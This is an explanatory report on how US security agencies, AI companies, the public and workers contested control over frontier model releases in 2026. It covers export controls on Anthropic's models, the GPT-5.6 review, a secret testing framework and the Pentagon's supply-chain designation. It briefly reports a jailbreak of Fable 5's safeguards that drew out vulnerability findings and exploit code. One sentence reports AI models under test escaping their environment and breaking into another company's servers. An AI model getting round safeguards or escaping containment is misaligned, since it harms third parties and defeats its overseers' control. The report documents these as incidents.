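# Who Decides on Frontier AI: Security Agencies, Companies, the Public and Workers

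## The decisions at stake and who can make them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones available. A model can fall behind the frontier within months as better ones are released. A few companies, most of them American, build these models. Customers use them to write software, do research and run offices, and armed forces and intelligence services have begun to use them too. A model that can find weaknesses in software is as useful to intruders as to defenders. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, traces the US government's role in model releases to this kind of ability in Mythos, a model that the company Anthropic announced in April 2026.

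Until 2026, AI companies mostly decided for themselves what to build and whom to sell it to. That year the government began to take over some of those choices on national security grounds, while citizens' groups and AI company employees asked for a say too. Much of the dispute since then has been about who gets to decide and who has to be asked.

### The labs and the official bodies

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute in Washington, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead of other developers. These are the companies, or "labs", that come up most often:

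- OpenAI: the maker of ChatGPT and the GPT models.
- Anthropic: the maker of the Claude models, and of Mythos and Fable, the models at the centre of the events of 2026.
- Google DeepMind: Google's AI lab, based in London, which makes the Gemini models.
- SpaceXAI: Elon Musk's lab, formerly xAI, which Musk has promised to rename again, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*.
- Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia: large US technology companies that also develop frontier models.
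- DeepSeek and Moonshot AI: Chinese developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

On the official side:

- The US Commerce Department: it administers export controls, the legal restrictions on giving goods, software or knowledge to foreigners.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation: the Commerce Department body that tests AI models.
- The US Department of War, until recently the Department of Defense and still often "the Pentagon": the largest military customer.
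- The Super Intelligence Force: a White House task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, announced in October 2026.
- The UK AI Security Institute: a government research body that studies and tests advanced models.
- The EU's AI Office: the regulator for general-purpose models under the EU AI Act.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that it made testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. The new agreements let government staff evaluate a model before and after its public release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that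 developers may hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. The centre's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations among its tasks, with a focus on cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical weapons, but does not mention a power to stop a release.

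The centre's new name follows from an executive order of 29 September 2026, which replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) in official usage (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Only the label changed, and most people still write CAISI. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate.

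Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has a similar role. It advises but does not license. The institute says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it also develops and tests ways to reduce them. The UK government's website places it in the Cabinet Office, but the institute's own site still lists the science department as its parent.

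### Five decisions

To train a frontier model, a company runs enormous amounts of data through thousands of chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's parameters throughout. The decision to train is largely a decision to spend money. This is the earliest point at which anyone could object, but it is also when objectors have the least evidence, because nobody knows precisely what the finished model will be able to do.

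Companies usually use a newly trained model internally before any customer has access to it. Staff use it to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. How freely they may do this, and with what supervision, is a separate decision, and outsiders can't easily tell when it has been made.

A company can release a model gradually or to only some users. OpenAI set a precedent in 2019 by publishing GPT-2 in stages so that people had time to assess each version. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes how labs have since built tiers of access, and distinguishes three groups that want access before the general public: governments, independent evaluators, and the security researchers who use models to repair their own systems. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model once people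 have downloaded it.

Military and police use raises the question of who sets the limits when the buyer is a state with the power to use force. The company can write limits into its terms, and the agency can refuse to buy on those terms. In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on classified networks (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). Few people outside those networks can check what the models do there.

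How fast labs build the next model depends on many decisions about budgets, hiring and chip orders, which each lab makes while watching the others. Governments also have views on the pace. President Trump has opposed efforts to slow development, arguing that restrictions could help China, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026).

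### What each actor can do

The company decides where no law or order applies. Its directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive and approve the largest spending, and managers decide the rest. Everyone else has to persuade or force the company. The table outlines the ways they can do this, some of which nobody has used yet.

| Decision | Owners and boards | Legislatures and courts | Security agencies | Employees | The public |
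|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to train | Approve or refuse the spending | Can require risk assessments or forbid some training | Can restrict trade in chips | Refuse the work; resign | Oppose data centre permits; vote |
| Use inside the company | Set internal rules | Can require reports and inspections | Can bar foreign staff through export controls | Report problems; refuse; disclose | Almost none |
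| Release, and to whom | Choose the date, the customers and the safeguards | Can set conditions; can overturn an agency's order | Ask for early access or delay; impose export controls | Warn managers; disclose; resign | Answer consultations; vote |
| Military and police use | Accept, limit or decline contracts | Can ban uses or withhold funds; hear lawsuits | Write contract terms; cancel; exclude a supplier | Refuse projects; bargain | Vote; press local councils over police purchases |
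| Pace of the next model | Set budgets and hiring | Can impose waiting periods | Encourage speed; restrict chips | Act together; resign | Vote; oppose data centre permits |

Legislatures have the widest powers here, but they are slow. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents from a developer and evaluate its models, and it may use independent experts for the evaluation. The US Congress has passed no comparable statute, and the Center for American Progress argues that the president took control of releases without explicit authority from Congress. The center proposes that Congress grant a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

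Courts can act only after someone sues. A company can challenge an order against itself, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, which bars a supplier from certain government work. An ordinary citizen would find it much harder to challenge such an order, because they would first have to show a US court how it injured them in particular.

Security agencies (defence ministries, intelligence services, national security councils and export control offices) can often act under powers they already have. Contracts are one source of leverage, but only over companies that want government business. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure, by contract clauses or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system on which their missions depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and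 approval. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year.

An AI company must comply with export controls. US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A security agency was therefore restricting who could use a model inside the company. Earlier that month, the administration had issued an executive order that, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), authorised no mandatory licensing.

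Employees know things that outsiders do not, and a lab cannot easily replace them. One engineer can refuse a task or resign over it. A group can try collective bargaining, in which a union negotiates with the employer on behalf of a defined set of workers. Staff at Google DeepMind have campaigned for this. Employees can also disclose what they have seen, and the law protects some disclosures. But revealing classified material without permission is a crime, so employees can legally disclose less as work moves onto classified networks.

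The public's strongest direct power is local. A data centre needs land, electricity and usually a permit, which residents can oppose or, in some places, vote on. Residents can block a data centre this way, but the company can try to build in another county, and blocking the building doesn't determine who may use a model or for what.

### Informed, consulted, able to block, able to decide

Companies and governments often say that they have sought "input", which can mean anything from a web form to a binding vote. The usual tool for telling these apart is *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), which ranks forms of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. Sherry Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for run-down urban neighbourhoods. She counted the bottom two of the ladder's eight rungs, manipulation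 and therapy, as no participation at all. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism. In her ranking, citizens hold power only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

People who are informed learn what officials intend, often late, and in Arnstein's words "with no channel provided for feedback and no power for negotiation". People who are consulted can answer through surveys or hearings, but nobody has to act on their answers. Placation goes slightly further by giving a few citizens seats on a board, where they may advise, but officials keep the right to decide.

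A veto belongs higher on Arnstein's ladder, and her Philadelphia case suggests what it requires. Residents there won five of the eleven seats on the committee that made policy for the programme. The city agency could not send a plan to the city council until the residents' organisation had reviewed it and the two sides had negotiated a settlement of any differences. The organisation also received more than $20,000 a month, which it used to hire its own planners. Federal law still gave the council the final decision. In New Haven, residents reached the next rung, delegated power, with eleven of twenty-one seats and responsibility for drafting the whole plan. Of the first seventy-five cities in the programme, Arnstein counted only about fifteen that shared power to a significant degree, and all but one of them did so after angry demands from residents.

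*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) sets out a scale for AI that runs from level 0, where a company or government decides alone, to level 5, where a democratic system also controls when and how democratic processes are used. At level 1, a public process informs the decision. At level 2, it produces a finished rule that takes effect unless the company or government amends or vetoes it. From level 3, the result is binding. The company or government holds the veto at level 2, whereas residents held one in Philadelphia, so a description of an AI policy that includes "a veto" needs to specify who holds it.

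Most existing practice ranks low on either scale. *The Right to AI* (2025) places the users of AI systems at informing or consultation at best. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places many participatory projects at a similar level, including one-off consultations and transparency reports that give nobody an enforceable right. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force answer to the president and the White House chief of staff and are to work with consumers, public-interest organisations and religious groups, The American Bazaar reported. Working with these groups counts as consultation unless they receive some right to block or amend decisions.

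The ladder is a reliable way to grade power, but a higher rung is not automatically a better arrangement. Arnstein admitted that real programmes might need 150 rungs, and that neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc. She also took seriously complaints that community control is more expensive and less efficient. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a binding process with uninformed or unrepresentative participants can commit everyone to a bad decision.

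### Securitisation

The term securitisation comes from a group of scholars known as the Copenhagen School. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the standard account in a 1998 book, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarises. They asked how an issue comes to count as a threat, rather than what the threats are. Somebody with standing, usually a political leader, presents an issue as a matter of survival. If the relevant audience accepts this, that person can take the issue out of ordinary politics and use measures that people would otherwise have resisted.

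The theory is weakest in its account of the audience. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the scholarship, finds that the founders said little about who has to agree or how to tell whether they have. The review distinguishes moral support from a formal mandate, such as a vote in a legislature. Tony Blair went to war in Iraq in 2003 with Parliament's vote but without public support. If the Center for American Progress is right about the missing statutory authority, the American decisions on AI in 2026 lacked even the formal mandate.

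Some later scholars doubt that securitisation needs a dramatic break with normal politics, and look at routine instruments and practices. Their account seems to fit frontier AI better, since NSPM-11 consists mostly of procurement rules and deadlines. The companies have also contributed to securitisation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds national security language throughout their submissions to the government's AI Action Plan, and argues that such language turns policy choices with several legitimate answers into questions of national survival.

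A securitised issue can still involve a real threat, and RUSI accepts that frontier AI warrants some security attention. It objects that a narrow few now settle who may use the models, on terms that outsiders cannot see. This restricts participation by limiting who may know the terms and who may object to them. Under the June 2026 executive order, a classified threshold determines which models the government previews before release. NSPM-11 called for a classified annex, and it ends with the standard clause that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court. Someone who wants to argue that the threshold is too low, or that an agency has applied it unfairly, has no public text to cite. Arnstein described informing citizens as potentially the most important first step towards real participation, and residents in the Model Cities programme who lacked information could not properly review the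 plans they were given. In the EU, by contrast, anyone can read the articles under which the AI Office may demand access to a model.

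## How the US government came to approve model releases in 2026

On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, Donald Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. For more than a year afterwards, the White House put rapid development ahead of safeguards. That changed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, was skilled at hacking. On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with three more developers, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described "a sharp change" in the administration's approach.

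Officials disagreed about how far to go. Some publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new medicines before companies can sell them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. A draft order in May ruled that out and called the scheme voluntary, but it would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The White House shelved the draft, and the version Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, noted one other significant change, which was to add the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department took a leading role itself.

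### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test and a voluntary framework. The test measures how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, let the government examine the model, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get early access.

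The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to trusted partners, and the order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model before everyone else gets it. A developer that followed every step could keep a finished model from ordinary customers for well over a month.

The White House has since relied on section 3(c), which states that nothing "in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because it stops officials from citing section 3 as their authority but not from using other powers that Congress has given them, which section 5 expressly preserves.

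Lawyers noticed early that the order did more than invite cooperation. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called it "voluntary in form" but pointed to what it set up, including the NSA's benchmarks and the review window. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order rested on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned instead that the order might be too weak, leaving gaps if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks.

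In June, officials told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 is for general use and came with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations under the Project Glasswing programme, which use it to defend computer systems.

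Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of the findings. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June.

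Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints Bloomberg's report. The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or giving any "foreign person" anywhere access to it. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by a US non-profit, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled both models that night for all customers, including Americans.

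The letter affected American customers because export controls also cover access by foreigners inside the United States, which is known as a "deemed export". The letter therefore barred access for a Canadian engineer in Ohio as well as one in Toronto. To comply and keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to check every user's nationality at the moment of use, which it had no reliable way to do.

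Business customers made this even harder, because many connect their own software to a model through a programming interface. The model's maker can see which company sent a request but not which employee made it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that the control could cover internal tools and automated agents if foreign staff or contractors used them, even indirectly. Anthropic had no time to build a filter, so it could comply only by switching the models off.

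The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on a list attached to his letter, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to the letter as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable, so selected users regained the version with fewer safeguards while the public still waited for the more heavily protected one. Another letter on 30 June ended the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to customers on 1 July. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the episode lasted eighteen days.

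### The legal authority

The Commerce Department's export control arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something that didn't previously require one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

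According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, or remote use of a model as an export. An earlier rule covered only model weights, the trained parameters. When someone types a question to Fable 5, they receive an answer, but the model stays on the provider's computers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on the bureau's website, officials wrote that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the bureau lacks that power.

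The letter's geographical reach is harder to defend. Mayer Brown accepts that a model with offensive abilities could plausibly interest foreign intelligence services. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and the letter covered every foreigner, including citizens of close US allies. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked in a letter of 18 June whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before it controls an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada also sued, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's powers.

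Lifting the controls did not settle whether the department had the power to impose them. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, defended the procedure at a House hearing in July. He said that the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications but don't have to approve an is-informed letter, and that there had been no interagency review of this one. So fewer departments were involved in imposing the licence requirement than would normally be involved in granting a licence under it.

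### Recklessness, or a capability already available

Officials blamed Anthropic's behaviour. Two days after the order, Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior administration official said the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. The administration told Axios that Amazon had raised its concerns and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. Kessler later gave the House a different reason, saying the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Both explanations could be true, but they support different remedies. Officials can set a deadline for a company that is slow to fix a flaw, but if a model is too dangerous to spread, they have reason to restrict it even when its maker cooperates.

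Anthropic denied that there was much to fix. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and repair the flaws in it. Other public models could do this without a bypass. More than 100 security specialists also said the capability was already available elsewhere.

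After studying Amazon's report, Anthropic said that three less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities and that all eight models it tried could reproduce the single demonstration of an exploit. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. If Anthropic's result is right, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners did not keep that ability from China.

Anthropic was testing a claim about its own product, with a great deal of money at stake, but it named the models and described the results. Officials have published nothing comparable. The tests show that what Amazon's researchers extracted was commonplace, but they do not rule out that a more determined attacker could have extracted something worse by the same route. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once, although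 nobody had found one for Fable 5.

The charge of recklessness is harder to assess because it depends on correspondence that outsiders haven't seen. The four House members asked when officials first raised the problem with Anthropic, whether they had asked it to pause voluntarily, and how long they waited before sending the order. Without answers, the public has only the accounts of unnamed officials and the accused company.

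CAISI might have helped to resolve this. When members of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers thought well of the protections that its secretary had judged insufficient three days after launch. But CAISI's public reports are on hold, so only Anthropic's summary of the researchers' view is available.

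To get the models back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company also promised the government expanded early access to future models, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for its tests. Anthropic maintained throughout that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a transparent and fair process.

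### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, raised the same concern two weeks later. The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI, without a legal order, to release the model only to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke on 24 June to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

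OpenAI agreed to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Altman told employees that the administration would approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5, the company opened a preview to around 20 organisations, a figure given in *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI said it was limiting the preview at the government's request and had told the government who was taking part. On social media, Altman called the limited launch "bad news".

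Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. In a statement quoted by DW, OpenAI also said it did not believe that this kind of process "should become the long-term default".

CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 8 July Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, which the company scheduled for the next day. A White House official objected to that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

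All this happened before the framework existed. The agencies had until 1 August to finish it, so in June and July officials and companies were working out access one model at a time.

### The framework nobody outside can read

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework was complete, but would not say what was in it or who had seen it. The order classified the test and the threshold, but not the framework. When asked about this, the official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

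The next day, White House staff went through the text with a group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia. They told the companies they would not publish the text but would hold a public event to promote it later that month, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

Outsiders know about the contents only from people briefed at those meetings. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is closed (its developer keeps the parameters private), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The text doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks". The latter also sounds broader than the standard in the order, which required the NSA to set its threshold by cyber capabilities alone. Various officials conduct the review, with no single office in charge, and they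 encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the developer's employees have only limited access. If that account is accurate, the framework governs internal use as well as release. A lab that normally uses new models for its own research straight away might have to wait up to a month, which could matter more to it than a delay in sales.

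The framework does not cover open-weight models, and it explicitly does not restrict them after release. This could help companies that are trying to catch up, since they would face fewer demands. But Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, found that some of them feared customers might prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Companies that weren't at the meeting could not read the framework to judge which outcome was more likely. In September, a coalition of groups from left and right called for the framework to be published, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that the secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules. Nobody had said whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework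 under wraps* (2026), so foreign governments were guessing too.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four agencies for the text of the White House framework for testing AI models. It sued on 1 September, when they had produced nothing. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It had still not been published on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear about it. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

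### Whether this is licensing

A licence is permission that someone can refuse, with a penalty for going ahead without it. Anthropic was legally subject to a licensing requirement for eighteen days in June, so "de facto" is too weak a term for that period. Applied to GPT-5.6 and later models, the term is a claim that developers now wait for approval even though no law or order requires them to.

The Center for American Progress argues that the government's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. In its view, the order against Anthropic is an implicit threat to every developer that receives a "voluntary" request. Kessler came close to confirming this in July, when a congressman asked him how the government could compel the next lab to come forward. He answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".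 S&P Global took him to mean companies that do not follow the process in the June order.

Even after the controls ended, Anthropic was still settling with the government who could have Mythos 5. On 30 June, with no licence requirement left on either model, the company wrote that it was continuing to coordinate with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more partners at home and abroad. It may have had good reasons to consult officials about such a powerful hacking tool.

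Critics with very different politics use the same phrase. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would burden companies more than the Biden administration's policy had. The Center for American Progress worries more about favouritism. It imagines a president giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or holding back a company's model while approving one from a rival in which he has invested. The center does not allege that either has happened. It allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that no published rule, court or vote in Congress would prevent an illegitimate one.

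The government's reply is partly persuasive. OpenAI received a request, which it could lawfully have refused. According to Axios's source, it had also been working with officials on the release since before the order against Anthropic, so fear of the same treatment can't fully explain its cooperation. The delay lasted thirteen days, about what Altman had told his staff to expect. But the Commerce Secretary wanted every relevant agency to approve the model, and the administration vetted customers one at a time, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that release decisions rest entirely with the companies. The official also overstated section 3(c) of the June order by telling Axios that the order bars mandatory licensing.

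No developer is publicly known to have declined a government request and released its model anyway, so outsiders don't know whether the government would have allowed it. "De facto licensing" fairly describes how Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 reached the public in June and July, but it is less certain that the term fits the routine since August. Protect Democracy alleges that officials apply the review to each new frontier model, but it makes this allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party has reason to think is true but cannot yet prove.

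The table sets out who made each decision, and how anyone outside the government and the companies came to know of it.

| Decision | Date in 2026 | Who made it | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June | The president | The Federal Register printed it |
| Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | Commerce Secretary Lutnick | Anthropic announced it; Bloomberg obtained the letter |
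| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | By 25 June | Two White House offices | Press reports; OpenAI confirmed it |
| Exemption for selected users of Mythos 5 | 26 June | Lutnick | Axios saw the letter; the list of users is secret |
| End of the licence requirement | 30 June | Lutnick | Anthropic announced it; the press quoted the letter |
| Threshold for covered models | Due 1 August | The director of the NSA | Classified |
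| Voluntary framework | Complete by 3 August | Treasury, War and Homeland Security, with others | Accounts from people briefed on it |

Even members of Congress had trouble finding out who was in charge. In their letter of 18 June, House members asked, among other things, who in the administration decides whether access can be restored. The framework does not seem to have made this clearer, since it reportedly spreads the review across several offices.

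Protect Democracy contrasts this with how the industry handled an accident in July, when AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the end of August, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two outside evaluators, had published their own analysis. Researchers could read and dispute both, but they could not find out whether the government's review checks for that kind of failure.

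The lawsuit seeks only unclassified material: the text, the participants, the terms, and the criteria for granting or withholding access. That material would show whether the written terms let a company decline without consequences, and whether it can appeal. It would not reveal the threshold, because the order keeps that classified and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A company that thinks the NSA has wrongly counted its model as covered may therefore have to argue its case without knowing the threshold.

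## Whether a company can refuse a military use

Anthropic had been in court against the Pentagon for three months when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk.

Anthropic and the Pentagon had worked together until then. The military first used Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon included Anthropic in a $200 million AI contract.

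### The two exceptions

Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The first prohibition covers systems that identify a target, determine that the conditions for an attack are met and fire, all without human involvement. The company said that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

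In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what happened next, based on the court's opinion. Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept the language. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, and that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do business with it.

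Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. Anthropic told the court that the department was contradicting itself by calling Claude a security risk while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. But it takes time to replace software that people depend on, even when the buyer has good reason to distrust the supplier.

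The department's reasons came mostly from a memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. Michael cited Anthropic's refusal and its ability to alter its models and their safeguards. He also described an episode involving Palantir, a defence contractor that used Claude in the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had questioned that use, and Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic "would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested that the episode reflected a misunderstanding.

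### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code dates from 2011 and applies only to military procurement. It defines supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies to procurement across the federal government. Its definition covers "any person" who may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product to deny or disrupt its use.

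Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 act. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that Anthropic therefore had to challenge the section 3252 designation separately, in a federal trial court in San Francisco. In that case, Anthropic also challenged Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with the company. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

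| | Trial court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Judges | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao; Karen Henderson dissented |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Other measures under review | The ban across federal agencies; the ban on contractors' dealings | None |
| Did Anthropic's conduct fit the definition? | No | Yes |
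| Free speech | The government retaliated against protected speech | The government acted over a contract term |
| Notice and hearing | Inadequate | Adequate, although they came afterwards |
| Result | The designation and the wider bans fell; the Pentagon may stop buying | The designation stands |

### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Lin had temporarily blocked the measures in March. Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic* reports that she traced section 3252 to worries about counterfeit parts and malicious code in a globalised industry. She found that Anthropic's advocacy and bargaining did not appear connected to that kind of conduct.

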